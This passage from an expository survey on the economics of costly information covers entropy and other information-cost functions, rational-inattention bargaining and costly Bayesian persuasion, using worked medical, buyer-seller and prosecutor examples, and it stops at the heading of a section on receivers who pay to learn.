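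A finite cost is plausible if the answer already exists and someone only has to look it up. An infinite cost is plausible if the evidence comes from noisy samples, since no finite number of them settles the question. But the log-likelihood-ratio cost is also infinite for test C, whose positive result proves that the patient is ill, so it can't describe a conclusive biopsy or any other evidence that rules out a state. Bordoli and Iijima point out that models of repeated experimentation often rely on such evidence.

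The choice of cost function also affects how accuracy responds to the stakes. Suppose the doctor earns 1 for naming the right state, and each cost is scaled so that she buys exactly 80% accuracy. If the reward rises to 2, her accuracy rises to 94% under the entropy cost, 90% under the log-likelihood-ratio cost and 100% under the quadratic cost. If it rises to 10, she makes about one mistake in a million under the entropy cost and one in 58 under the log-likelihood-ratio cost. Under the absolute-linear cost, she buys either nothing or certainty, depending on the reward, because her reward and her cost are both proportional to the gap. No scaling makes her strictly prefer 80% accuracy to both.

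### Learning in small steps

Each formula so far assigns a cost to an experiment as if it happened all at once. People can often learn in stages, deciding after each result whether to continue, which can cost much less.

Under the quadratic cost, repeating a weak test can cost far less than running one accurate test. Suppose a test is positive for 1% of ill patients and no healthy ones, so it costs 0.01², or 0.0001. A doctor who runs it up to 500 times, with independent results, incurs a total cost of at most 0.05 and misses fewer than 1% of the ill. A single test that accurate would cost 0.99. With still weaker tests and more runs, she could get almost full information at almost no cost. So the quadratic cost makes sense only if repetition is impossible, or if the formula already covers everything a person might do.

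*The Indirect Cost of Information* characterises the costs that result from acquiring information through the lowest-cost sequence of steps. These costs are monotone, and they never exceed the cost of a first step plus the expected cost of a second step that together yield the same information. The entropy cost satisfies both conditions, as does every posterior-separable cost that uses the same v at all priors. For these costs, acquiring the information in one step or two has the same expected cost, because the expected change in v over the whole path is the sum of the expected changes over the steps.

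With two states, we can work out v from the cost of a tiny experiment. Let p be the current probability of illness, and suppose a tiny experiment moves it up or down by d with equal chance, at a cost of k(p)d²/2. Choose v so that its second derivative is k. Each experiment then raises the expected value of v by as much as the experiment costs. If the doctor continues until she reaches the posteriors she wants, her total expected cost is the expected v of the posterior minus v of the prior. This cost is posterior-separable, and its shape depends on how k varies with p.

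- If she reuses one instrument at a fixed price, her belief moves less and less as she becomes surer, because d is proportional to p(1 − p). The price of moving the belief a given distance then grows like 1/[p(1 − p)]², and v is (2p − 1) log [p/(1 − p)]. At even prior odds, this is the log-likelihood-ratio cost with equal weights.
- If k is 1/[p(1 − p)], which grows more slowly near certainty, v is minus the entropy, and the entropy cost comes out.

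Stephen Morris and Philipp Strack studied the fixed instrument in 2018, in continuous time. Their decision maker watches a noisy process whose drift depends on the state, and her cost is proportional to the time she spends watching. Pomatto and colleagues describe the expected cost as having the log-likelihood-ratio form, with weights that fall with the squared distance between states. But with more than two states, a single instrument can produce only some distributions of posteriors. Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford let the decision maker choose how her beliefs move at each moment. They arrive at *neighbourhood-based* costs, which include the entropy cost and can make nearby states harder to tell apart.

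These results depend on what people can do and how patient they are. In Weijie Zhong's work, a decision maker who discounts the future does best by waiting for rare signals that make her belief jump.

Alexander Bloedel and Zhong ask which costs cannot be lowered by running a sequence of experiments instead. Bordoli and Iijima report that all such costs satisfy Pomatto and colleagues' third axiom, which concerns experiments that work only some of the time. These costs also satisfy *mixture convexity*, which means that if the doctor gets one of two experiments at random and knows which one she got, the combination costs no more than the average of the two.

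### Newer families

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly relaxed one assumption at a time. Bloedel and colleagues generalize the entropy cost while keeping it easy to work with. Their *f-information* uses a convex function f to compare the distribution of signals in each state with a common benchmark distribution, which is the one that minimizes the total difference. For the entropy cost, the benchmark is the overall frequency of each signal. The family includes all posterior-separable costs and others. One subfamily applies the same one-variable function to each state and adds up the results, weighted by the prior. Only the entropy cost in this subfamily is posterior-separable. The subfamily's version of the logit rule replaces the exponential with another function, so a modeller can let accuracy respond to the stakes more or less strongly than it does under the entropy cost.

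*Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (Ui, 2026) narrows this to a one-parameter family of costs. The choice rule still has a closed form, with a power-like function replacing the exponential in the logit rule. Under the logit rule, someone who ever takes an action takes it with positive probability in every state. In Ui's family, how people's actions in each state depend on payoffs varies with the parameter.

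Bordoli and Iijima start from the log-likelihood-ratio cost and apply an idea from production economics, that a balanced mix of goods is usually cheaper to make than a large amount of a single good. They assume that the cost is mixture convex, that two different experiments together cost at most the sum of their separate costs, and that running the same experiment k times costs exactly k times as much as running it once.

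In one special case, the cost is the highest value that the log-likelihood-ratio formula gives over a set of possible weights. Suppose the doctor pays only for the direction of evidence that costs more. A test that is positive for half of the ill and 10% of the healthy costs 0.511, as does a test that is positive for 90% of the ill and half of the healthy. Two runs of either test cost 1.022, but one run of each costs only 0.879, because the two tests have their higher costs in opposite directions. This cost is the maximum of several posterior-separable costs. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (2025) uses the same kind of representation for a much broader class of monotone costs.

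The other special case replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a *Rényi divergence*. With two states and equal weights, this is minus the logarithm of Σ_s √(P(s in state 1) × P(s in state 2)), times a constant. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) showed that every monotone measure of the difference between two distributions that adds up over independent experiments is an average of Rényi divergences. Test A costs 0.223 and two runs cost 0.446. Test C costs 0.347, so conclusive evidence now has an infinite cost only if it is certain to arrive in every state. With this cost, a person facing two states can also do best by using three actions for a whole range of payoffs.

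Under the Rényi cost, as under the quadratic cost, a person can lower the expected cost of learning by repeating an experiment. Learning the state for certain in a single experiment has infinite cost, but an experiment that reveals the state one time in ten, and otherwise reveals nothing, costs only 0.105. Repeating it until it reveals the state takes ten tries on average, for an expected total cost of about 1.05. The Rényi cost therefore suits situations in which a person has one chance to learn, and the log-likelihood-ratio cost suits those in which she can keep sampling.

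## Should the cost of an experiment depend on what you already believe?

Under the log-likelihood-ratio cost, test A costs every doctor the same. Under the entropy cost, it costs less for a doctor who is already fairly sure, because the test has less uncertainty to remove. With λ = 1, test A costs 0.193 if 50% of her patients are ill, 0.0082 if 1% are, and 0.0008 if 0.1% are.

A cost is *experiment-based* if it depends only on the experiment, as in statistical decision theory since Abraham Wald's 1950 work. It is *posterior-based* if it depends on the distribution of posteriors, and so also on the prior. The log-likelihood-ratio, supnorm and quadratic costs are experiment-based. The entropy cost and all other posterior-separable costs that use the same v at all priors are posterior-based.

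A laboratory charges the same for a blood test whatever the doctor believes, which supports a cost that depends only on the experiment. Ravid (2018), in *Bargaining with Rational Inattention*, defends the entropy cost, which also depends on prior beliefs, because people find a routine transaction easier to follow than an unusual one. Experiment-based costs can describe reading information as well as producing it, if we let the state be what a report says and the cost be the effort of reading it with a given level of care.

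### Why no price list generates the entropy cost

Suppose each experiment has a fixed price. A doctor who wants a particular distribution of posteriors will buy the cheapest experiment that produces it from her prior. Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2022), in *Experimental Cost of Information*, call the amount she pays the *induced cost* of that distribution. If h(P) is the price of experiment P, the induced cost of a distribution μ is

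c(μ) = the lowest h(P) among experiments P that turn the prior into μ.

They then ask which posterior-based costs some price list could induce.

At even odds, test A leads to a posterior probability of illness of 0.8 or 0.2. If 1% of patients are ill, it leads to 0.039 or 0.0025. Any experiment that produces the first distribution of posteriors from even odds also produces the second from a prior of 1%, and vice versa. The two doctors therefore choose from the same set of experiments, and if each experiment has a fixed cost, the lowest cost is the same for both. The entropy cost is 0.193 for the doctor who starts at even odds and 0.0082 for the other, so it cannot be derived from fixed costs of experiments.

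The same reasoning rules out many other costs. Suppose a price list induces a posterior-based cost that shrinks to zero as the prior approaches certainty about some state. Each experiment must then have the same cost at every prior that gives all states some probability. That cost is close to zero near certainty, so it is zero at all of these priors, and the only such cost that a price list can induce is the one that makes all information free. This excludes every posterior-separable cost that uses the same v at all priors and keeps v finite at certainty, including the one based on residual variance.

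To say exactly which costs survive, Denti and colleagues needed to compare distributions of posteriors that start from different priors. Mean-preserving spreads only compare distributions with the same average, and therefore the same prior. They define an *experimental order*, in which one distribution ranks at least as high as another if every experiment that generates it is Blackwell more informative than some experiment that generates the other. When the priors are the same, this order matches the ranking by mean-preserving spreads.

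A price list can induce a cost if and only if the cost is equal for any two distributions that tie in the experimental order. For a cost that is monotone at each prior, this is equivalent to being monotone in the experimental order. The entropy cost is not monotone in that order. Test A used at a prior of 1% ranks above test B used at a prior of 50% because A is more informative, but the entropy cost is 0.0082 for A and 0.114 for B.

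### Pricing every experiment at one prior

We can remove this dependence by choosing a *reference prior*, such as equal probabilities for all states, and charging everyone what an experiment would cost someone with that prior. Test A then costs 0.193 for every doctor. The new cost is monotone if the original is, and posterior-separable if the original is, with a v that changes with the person's prior.

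The repaired entropy cost also keeps a version of the logit rule. The person behaves as if her prior were the reference prior and each payoff were multiplied by the state's true prior probability divided by its reference probability. The doctor from the last section earns 1 for naming the right state, with λ = 0.72 and 30% of her patients ill. Under the entropy cost, she recognises 44% of the ill patients and wrongly diagnoses illness in 4.8% of the healthy ones. Under the repaired cost, with even odds as the reference, she acts as if a correct answer were worth 0.6 for an ill patient and 1.4 for a healthy one. She then recognises 36% of the ill and wrongly diagnoses illness in 3.4% of the healthy. She gathers less information because a lopsided prior no longer lowers its cost.

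If the reference prior were 30% instead, she would behave exactly as she did under the original entropy cost. So the repair requires the modeller to choose a reference prior, which affects the predictions, and the theory doesn't determine which one is right.

### A buyer who has to read the contract

The dispute has larger consequences in games, where a player's "prior" about another player's move depends on the equilibrium itself. Ravid (2020), in *Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention*, studies a seller who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to a buyer. The offer is hard to understand, like a long contract with many add-ons, and the buyer incurs an entropy cost of k per unit of information to learn its full price. Suppose she knows the good is worth v = 90 to her, and k = 10.

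If she could see the price, the seller would ask for 90 and she would accept. When she has to pay for attention, a price of 50 is also an equilibrium:

1. Suppose the buyer is sure that the seller asks for 50. She has no uncertainty about the price, so no experiment can reduce it, and every experiment costs her nothing.
2. She chooses an experiment that shows whether the price is 50, and plans to buy only if it is.
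3. The seller would earn nothing from any other price, so he asks for 50.
4. Her belief is correct. She buys, gains 40 and pays nothing for attention.

If the seller asked for 60, the buyer would learn only that the price was not 50. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what she should believe after an event she gave zero probability, so we can assume that she expects the highest possible price and refuses. She would have accepted if she had seen the 60. The same argument works for every price up to 90, so an equilibrium can have any division of the surplus.

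The threat to check the price costs the buyer nothing because the cost depends on her belief about the seller's strategy. Games in which payoffs depend directly on such beliefs are called *psychological games*. If the cost depends only on the experiment, the buyer's payoff depends only on what the players do, so the game is an ordinary one.

### Ravid's refinement

Ravid keeps the entropy cost and excludes such threats. He calls an equilibrium *credible* if the buyer's strategy is still a best response when she is slightly unsure of the price. More precisely, her strategy must be a best response to every belief in some sequence that converges to the seller's actual strategy, and each belief must give every price positive probability.

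Suppose the buyer gives a price x a tiny probability ε. What she gains by reacting well to x is proportional to ε, and so is the cost of telling x apart from the price she expects. However small ε is, she has to weigh one against the other. If she accepts the expected price with probability π, she accepts x with probability

b(x) = π e^{(v−x)/k} / (π e^{(v−x)/k} + 1 − π).

She can no longer accept 50 and reject everything else, because b changes smoothly with the price.

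Trade can't be certain in a credible equilibrium. With π = 1 the formula gives b(x) = 1 for every price, so the seller would ask for far more than 90, and she would be better off refusing. If she accepts sometimes but not always, she must be indifferent, so the price is v. The seller chooses x to maximise x × b(x), and at the maximum x(1 − b(x)) = k. Setting x = v and b(x) = π gives

π = 1 − k/v.

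With v = 90 and k = 10, she accepts with probability 8/9 and the seller expects to earn 80. If he asked for 100 instead, she would accept 75% of the time and he would earn about 75. In equilibrium, the buyer gets nothing, and the surplus lost to failed trades is k. If k is at least v, no credible equilibrium has any trade.

The buyer's attention cost is still zero in this equilibrium, since she is sure that the price is 90. Ravid views this certainty as an approximation of slight uncertainty.

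The refinement doesn't always solve the problem. *Attention Holdup* (Fabbri, 2025) applies it to a game in which a producer chooses a product's quality, pays for it, and then sells at a fixed price to a consumer who incurs an entropy cost to learn the quality. In one credible equilibrium, the producer chooses a single quality with certainty. This equilibrium exists only because attention is free for a consumer whose beliefs are certain. Fabbri also requires the consumer's strategy to remain optimal when attention has an arbitrarily small extra cost that doesn't vanish at certainty. In every surviving equilibrium with positive quality, the producer randomises between zero quality and a quality worth more than the price.

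### The same bargain with experiment-based costs

Denti and colleagues take Ravid's game and assume only that the cost depends on the experiment and is zero if and only if the experiment is uninformative, and that the seller can ask for more than the good is worth. Without using a refinement, they show that trade fails with positive probability in every equilibrium. If there is any trade, the buyer expects a positive gain from her purchases, before the cost of information, and the seller randomises between prices below and above v.

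The proof turns on what happens if the buyer learns nothing. Her chance of buying is then the same at every price, so if she ever buys, the seller asks for the highest price, at which she should refuse. Trade therefore requires that she pay for some information. But she would not pay in any of the following cases:

- If she were always going to buy, she could buy without looking.
- If her purchases gave her no expected gain, she could refuse without looking.
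- If the seller never asked for more than v, buying without looking would be at least as good as anything she could do after learning, and it would cost her nothing.

So trade must sometimes fail, and the seller must sometimes ask for less than v and sometimes for more.

They work out an example in which the seller can ask for two thirds of the value, the value, or twice the value, and the cost is the entropy cost at a reference prior that gives each price equal probability. With v = 90 and k = 10, one equilibrium is:

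| Price | Chance that the seller asks for it | Chance that the buyer accepts | Seller's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12.2% | 75% | 45 |
| 90 | 83.7% | 50% | 45 |
| 180 | 4.1% | 25% | 45 |

The seller earns the same from every price, so he is willing to randomise. The buyer gains 1.83 on average from her purchases, and learning about the price costs her 0.87, so her net gain is about 0.96.

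This argument is shorter than Ravid's and needs no formula for the cost, but it allows more than one outcome. The example has an equilibrium for every probability of accepting 90 strictly between zero and two thirds, and others with no trade. The seller can't earn more than 60 in any of them, because when there is trade he must be willing to ask for 60. In Ravid's credible equilibrium he earns 80. Both approaches imply that trade sometimes fails, but they differ on whether the price is certain and whether the buyer gains.

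The equilibria with trade also depend on the buyer's freedom to design her experiment. Wolitzky (2023), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studies a buyer who sees the offer with noise that she can't choose, such as the price plus a normally distributed error. If there is trade, the seller asks for the whole value and the buyer sometimes refuses, as in Ravid's credible equilibrium. Ravid's equilibrium would also arise if the buyer saw the price with a logistic error and accepted whenever the reading was low enough.

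Wolitzky shows that trade disappears if the buyer instead has to pay for every informative signal and can only buy signals with well-behaved noise of this sort. If the seller randomised his price, she would accept only readings below some cutoff. But he has a single best price against any such cutoff, so he wouldn't randomise, and then she has no reason to pay for a signal. The equilibrium in the table holds because her chance of accepting falls as the price rises, in exactly the proportion that keeps the seller indifferent, which well-behaved noise can't achieve.

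### Does learning in steps justify the entropy cost?

Defenders of posterior-based costs can reply that people learn in stages. Even if each experiment has a fixed cost, the expected cost of a sequence of experiments depends on how soon the person expects to stop, which depends on her initial beliefs.

In an example from Denti and colleagues, test C is positive for half of ill patients and no healthy ones. Test C and all its garblings are free, and every other experiment costs 1. A doctor who wants to know for certain whether a patient is ill should run test C first. If it is positive, she is done, and if it is negative, she pays 1 for a conclusive test. Her expected cost is 1 minus half the prior probability of illness, which is 0.75 if that probability is 50% and 0.95 if it is 10%.

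Bloedel and Zhong (2020) show in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information* that, under mild conditions, if someone learns in the cheapest possible sequence of steps, the cost must depend on her prior unless it is always zero. Some people object to the entropy cost because money costs can't depend on beliefs. Bloedel and Zhong argue that this objection implicitly assumes all learning happens at once.

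Denti and colleagues accept that the cost can depend on the prior, but show that fixed prices limit how it can do so. Suppose that, with some price list, full information costs almost nothing for a doctor who is nearly sure that her patient is healthy. The procedure she uses must then cost very little when the patient is in fact healthy, say ε² on average. A doctor at even odds can start the same procedure and stop as soon as the probability of health falls below ε. Until she stops, that probability is at least ε, so she can't incur large costs that would be rare for healthy patients. Denti and colleagues show that her total expected cost is less than 2ε. She ends up either knowing the state or nearly sure that the patient is ill. Almost full information therefore costs her almost nothing too, whereas under the entropy cost it would cost her close to 0.693.

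The same kind of reasoning rules out a fixed capacity for attention, which many applications use. Suppose learning is free up to 0.1 nats and impossible beyond that. Test A uses 0.039 nats if 5% of patients are ill, so it is free, but 0.193 nats at even odds, so it is impossible. If the price of each step is fixed, however, a procedure that costs nothing on average when 5% are ill must cost nothing for both ill and healthy patients, so it must also be free at even odds.

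Learning in steps can produce the entropy cost if the cost of each step may depend on the person's current belief, since steps that each have the entropy cost add up to the entropy cost of the whole. Denti and colleagues answer that this is circular, because the aim was to explain why the cost of information depends on beliefs, and this approach assumes that the cost of each step does.

The two sides' theorems don't conflict. Bloedel and Zhong also show that if the price of each step is fixed, only one kind of posterior-separable cost with the same v at all priors can result. It is the cost of using a single instrument at a fixed price per reading, described in the last section, and it exists only when there are two states.

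Learning in steps doesn't settle which prediction is right for the bargaining game either. If the buyer can take as many steps as she likes, and each has a cost that doesn't depend on her beliefs, the seller must still randomise and trade must still sometimes fail. If each step has the entropy cost, every price up to v is an equilibrium again, and Ravid's refinement is still needed. The right choice of cost depends on whether checking a price is costly even when the buyer is already sure of it. With a long contract it plausibly is, since she has to read the clauses whatever she expects to find. If so, the experiment-based approach describes the game better.

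### When the difference doesn't matter

For one person with a fixed prior, the two approaches are interchangeable. Any posterior-based cost becomes an experiment-based cost if we use her prior as the reference, and she makes the same choices under both. The same is true in a game where players learn only about a state that nature draws from a fixed prior, because nothing the players do or expect changes that prior.

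The two cost functions differ again when the analyst compares people with different priors, or the same person before and after news. If the analyst estimates λ from patients who have even odds of being sick, then predicts how doctors screen for a rare disease, the two will give very different predictions.

Some models in which a buyer studies a seller's price avoid the free threats without changing the cost. In a 2015 model by Filip Matějka, the seller commits to a probability distribution over prices, and the buyer sees it before deciding how closely to look. She can't threaten to react arbitrarily to a different distribution, because she would see the change and respond in her own interest. Under the entropy cost, though, the seller can still lower the buyer's cost of attention by making prices easier to predict.

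## What changes in persuasion when the sender pays for the evidence?

The doctor and the buyer in the earlier sections each chose an experiment and then acted on its result. In *Bayesian persuasion*, one person, the *sender*, chooses the experiment, and another, the *receiver*, sees its result and acts. The sender can't lie about the result, so he can influence the receiver only through his choice of experiment.

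### The prosecutor and the judge

In the standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gains 1 from the right verdict and nothing from the wrong one, and she does what the prosecutor prefers when indifferent, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. Both initially believe this probability is 0.3. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

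With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With one that settles the question, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with this one:

| | Points to innocence | Points to guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| Guilty | 0 | 1 |

Out of 100 defendants, the evidence points to guilt for all 30 of the guilty and for 30 of the 70 innocent. A judge who sees such evidence thinks guilt and innocence equally likely, and convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time with or without the investigation, so it neither hurts nor helps her.

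When the judge convicts, she is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If the evidence against the people she convicts were any stronger, the prosecutor could let it point to a few more innocent people and she would still convict. She acquits only when she is certain of innocence, because if some guilty defendants went free, the prosecutor could change the investigation so that it pointed to them too, which would both add convictions and strengthen the evidence.

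### Stretching a string over a graph

Any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some experiment, so the prosecutor can choose among these distributions directly. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best one by graphing the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's probability of guilt. The payoff is 0 when that probability is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher.

A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph rises in a straight line from a height of 0 at the left edge to a height of 1 at 0.5, and then runs flat. If an investigation moves the judge to one of two beliefs, the prosecutor's expected payoff lies on the straight line between those two points of the graph, directly above the prior. The string's height at the prior is the highest expected payoff he can reach this way. At a prior of 0.3 that height is 0.6, and the best posteriors are 0 and 0.5, where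 the rising part of the string touches the graph. At priors of 0.5 or more, the string lies on the graph, so he does best not to investigate.

Economists call the string the *concave closure* of the graph, and the method *concavification*. The method works for any sender and receiver, though nobody can draw the graph when there are more than three states.

### When the prosecutor pays

The drawing assumes that the prosecutor's payoff depends only on the judge's final belief. If investigations are costly, his payoff normally also depends on how she reached that belief, and the method fails. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) show in *Costly Persuasion* that the method still works for posterior-separable costs. The prosecutor can't change the cost's prior term, so he can subtract the convex function v from the graph and stretch the string over what is left.

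Suppose he incurs the entropy cost at a price of k per bit, where a bit is 0.693 nats. The string then touches the new graph at 0.5 and at a lower belief x that satisfies

x(1 − x) = 2<sup>−2/k</sup> / 4.

If k is 2, x is 0.146, so the judge still sees a 14.6% chance of guilt when she acquits. Proving innocence with certainty costs the prosecutor too much, and some guilty defendants go free. At a prior of 0.3, she convicts 43% of the time. The prosecutor could still get a 60% conviction rate with the old investigation, but it would cost him 0.56 and leave him a net payoff of 0.04, compared with 0.22 from the cheaper one.

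The graph with v subtracted is the same for every prior, so the string touches it at the same two points. For any prior between 0.146 and 0.5, the judge ends up at one of those two beliefs, and the prior affects only how often she reaches each. She convicts 15% of the time at a prior of 0.2 and 72% at a prior of 0.4. Below 0.146 there is no investigation.

A higher k raises x, and at a prior of 0.3 the prosecutor stops investigating once k exceeds about 8. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) finds that costlier information pulls both posteriors towards the prior. Here the upper posterior can't fall, because the judge won't convict below one half.

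The posteriors stay fixed only if the cost is taken at the prior that the prosecutor and the judge share. Gentzkow and Kamenica object to this for something like a drug trial, whose cost shouldn't depend on what earlier studies found. They take the cost at a fixed reference belief, the same repair as in the last section. Concavification still works, because anyone who knows the prosecutor's prior and posterior can calculate what a person with the reference belief would have concluded from the same evidence. But the curve to subtract now changes with the prior, so the best posteriors move. With even odds as the reference and the same price per bit, the posterior after an acquittal is about 0.17 at a prior of 0.3 and 0.19 at a prior of 0.2. (Gentzkow and Kamenica's worked example reports 0.15 and a conviction rate of 43%. Those figures fit a cost taken at the shared prior, although the text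 describes one taken at even odds.)

The cost does not affect the judge's payoff, because she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting whenever she convicts. A higher cost always hurts the sender, but in other settings it can help the receiver. Gentzkow and Kamenica construct a case in which the state has two parts and the receiver cares mostly about the first. If evidence is free, the sender reveals the second part completely and nothing about the first. If it is slightly costly, he also reveals something about the first part, which makes the receiver better off.

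### Any monotone cost

Many monotone costs are not posterior-separable, and for those the sender's problem can't be solved by taking a concave envelope. In the July 2024 version of their paper, Cheng and Kim solve the prosecutor's problem for all monotone costs. Let f₁ be the probability that the judge convicts an innocent defendant, f₂ the probability that she convicts a guilty one, and μ the prior, which is below one half. An investigation with two possible results is enough, because merging all the results that lead to the same verdict changes no verdict and can't raise a monotone cost.

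1. Fix the overall conviction rate, w = μf₂ + (1 − μ)f₁. It can't exceed 2μ, since at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty.
2. Among the investigations with this conviction rate, raise f₁ and lower f₂ so that w stays the same. The ratios f₂/f₁ and (1 − f₁)/(1 − f₂) both fall, so the investigation becomes less informative and its cost can't rise.
3. Continue until the judge is only just willing to convict. At that point μf₂ = (1 − μ)f₁, which gives f₁ = w/(2(1 − μ)) and f₂ = w/(2μ).
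4. Choose w to maximise w − C(f₁, f₂). This is a problem with a single unknown.

For example, if the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, a conclusive investigation convicts 30% of defendants. An investigation that implicates half of the guilty and 3 in 14 of the innocent also convicts 30%, and it costs no more under any monotone cost. The sender therefore gains nothing by paying for stronger evidence than the judge needs to convict.

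With the quadratic cost (f₂ − f₁)², the gap f₂ − f₁ is w(1 − 2μ)/(2μ(1 − μ)). The prosecutor's payoff is w minus the square of this, which is highest at

w = 2μ²(1 − μ)² / (1 − 2μ)²,

unless that is more than 2μ, in which case he chooses 2μ. The switch happens at a prior of about 0.308. From there up to 0.5 he runs exactly the investigation he would run if evidence were free. The table compares this with the entropy cost at 2 per bit, taken at the shared prior.

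| Prior | Convictions, free evidence | Convictions, entropy | Posterior after acquittal, entropy | Convictions, quadratic | Posterior after acquittal, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0% | 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.090 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 15% | 0.146 | 14% | 0.150 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 43% | 0.146 | 55% | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 72% | 0.146 | 80% | 0 |

At a prior of 0.2, both costs cut convictions from 40% to about 15%, so that case alone wouldn't distinguish them. Beliefs after an acquittal would, if one could observe them at several priors, because under the quadratic cost they first rise with the prior and then fall to zero. The prosecutor also always investigates a little under the quadratic cost, however low the prior, because a little evidence has almost no cost. Under the entropy cost, he doesn't investigate when the prior is low enough.

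In the same one-dimensional problem, under the absolute-linear cost |f₂ − f₁|, the sender's payoff is proportional to w, so he runs the free-evidence investigation if the prior is above about 0.293 and no investigation below that. Under the log-likelihood-ratio cost, he does not run the free-evidence investigation at any prior, because a result that proves innocence has infinite cost.

### When the sender already knows something

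A company has usually seen its own laboratory results before it runs a clinical trial. The regulator then learns from the choice of trial as well as from its outcome, because a confident company might choose a tougher trial. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, models this situation with two states, good and bad. The sender privately sees a noisy signal, and her *type* is her resulting belief that the state is good. She publicly chooses an experiment, and the receiver approves if his final belief reaches a threshold. Every type's own belief is below that threshold.

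The cost comes from repeated sampling, as with the fixed instrument described earlier, but good and bad readings cost different amounts. In a clinical trial, bad news costs more if the company has to treat the patients who don't recover. An entrepreneur who pays engineers a bonus for each prototype feature that works pays more for good news.

Under these prices, the expected cost of a reading depends on the sender's type. Suppose a reading is right 80% of the time, and a good reading costs 10 while a bad one costs 1. A sender who thinks the good state has a 40% chance expects a reading to cost 4.96, while one who puts it at 20% expects 3.88. More confident senders are more likely to pass a test, but here they also expect to pay more for it.

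If experiments are free, only the first effect exists, and a more confident sender is always more willing to accept a tougher test. Economists call this the *single-crossing property*. Jiang proves that it still holds when experiments are costly, unless good news costs sufficiently more than bad news. Like most signalling games, this one has many equilibria, so he keeps only those that satisfy a standard refinement called *D1*. Under D1, a receiver who sees an unexpected experiment can't attribute it to one type of sender if another type would gain from choosing it under a wider range of the receiver's beliefs.

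With single-crossing, exactly one outcome survives. All types who experiment choose different experiments, so the receiver can work out the sender's type. Private information also leads to more evidence, because every type who experiments, except the least confident of all, may have to run a more informative experiment than she would if her type were public. Otherwise a less confident type would copy her.

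Single-crossing fails if good news is costly enough. A tougher test then no longer separates confident senders from the rest, and all types can run the same experiment in equilibrium. In one such equilibrium, the experiment is less informative than the one a sender with no private information would choose. Jiang shows that single-crossing also fails under the entropy cost, where pairs of types can choose the same experiment.

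The receiver gains nothing from persuasion in the equilibrium with the less informative experiment, or when all types choose different experiments, for the same reason as the judge. In these cases, the amount of evidence matters to him only if he can commit to a stricter threshold than he would choose when making the decision, as drug regulators and criminal courts do. With that commitment, if bad news costs more than good news, he does no worse when the sender's signal is private than when it is public. If good news costs much more, he does worse in some equilibria than if the sender had no private signal.

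### When the sender can run more experiments in secret

The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate depends on the judge seeing every test result. In practice, a sender can often run another test and hide the result if he dislikes it. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) let the sender commit to one public experiment and then privately run more, up to a limit that only he knows.

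If the receiver knew the sender's limit was, say, three experiments, secrecy wouldn't matter, because he could prove he was hiding nothing by running and publishing three worthless ones. If she doesn't know the limit, the outcome depends on the beliefs that the best public experiment produces. Dai and colleagues call a belief *credible* (in a different sense from Ravid's) if the sender couldn't gain by proving any state that the belief leaves possible. Both of the judge's posteriors are credible, because she already convicts at 0.5 and there is no guilt to prove at 0. The prosecutor can therefore still win a conviction 60% of the time in some equilibrium, whatever the judge believes about his limit.

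Suppose the receiver chooses 0 if the probability of the good state is below 1/3, 2 if it is from 1/3 to 2/3, and 3 if it is higher, and the sender's payoff equals her choice. At a prior of 1/4, the best public experiment leads to beliefs of 0 and 1/3 and gives the sender an average payoff of 1.5. But the belief of 1/3 is not credible, because at that belief the sender could run one more experiment to find out the state and publish the result only if it was good. This would raise his average payoff to 1.75 if the receiver suspected nothing. She does suspect it, so she lowers her belief if he publishes nothing more.

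Dai and colleagues show that if the receiver is unsure enough about how many experiments the sender can run, the sender's payoff is below 1.5 by at least a fixed amount in every equilibrium. If senders at every limit earned close to 1.5, a sender with one more experiment could copy the strategy of a sender with one fewer, then use the extra experiment to gain a fixed amount. With enough possible limits, these gains would add up to more than the highest payoff in the game. If the receiver is almost certain of the limit, though, some equilibrium gives the sender nearly 1.5.

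*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) also removes the public experiment. The sender can always run at least one experiment and the receiver sees only what he discloses, yet he can often do as well as with full commitment. Suppose the prosecutor can run one test or two, with equal chance. He uses a test that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and does so for 32% of the innocent instead of 43%. He runs it as often as he can and shows the judge one result, which points to guilt if he has such a result. An innocent defendant therefore still faces a result pointing to guilt 43% of the time. Because the judge allows for the possible second test, she puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50% after seeing such a result, rather than the 57% that a single test would imply. She convicts 60% of the time.

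This fails if there is any chance that the prosecutor can't run a test, because a guilty defendant would then sometimes come to court with no evidence against him. The judge can't convict when she sees no evidence, since every prosecutor would then show none. She must therefore acquit some guilty defendants, and the 60% can't be reached.

Arieli and Stewart's main result also covers the three-choice example, which seems to contradict Dai and colleagues. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what the receiver may believe after seeing something unexpected. Arieli and Stewart's basic equilibrium concept lets her disbelieve even conclusive proof of the good state if she didn't expect to see it, so the sender isn't tempted to look for it. Dai and colleagues require her to believe it. When Arieli and Stewart add that requirement, their condition for a sender whose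 payoff depends only on the receiver's action is the same as credibility.

In both models extra experiments are free, but Dai and colleagues also consider a constant cost for each one. The prosecutor's 60% is unchanged at any such cost, because he runs no extra experiments in that equilibrium. The loss from non-credible beliefs remains if the cost is small. In that case, the sender would do better if the receiver knew he couldn't afford more experiments, because the receiver would then have no reason to suspect him of hiding any.

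## What changes in persuasion when the receiver pays to learn?

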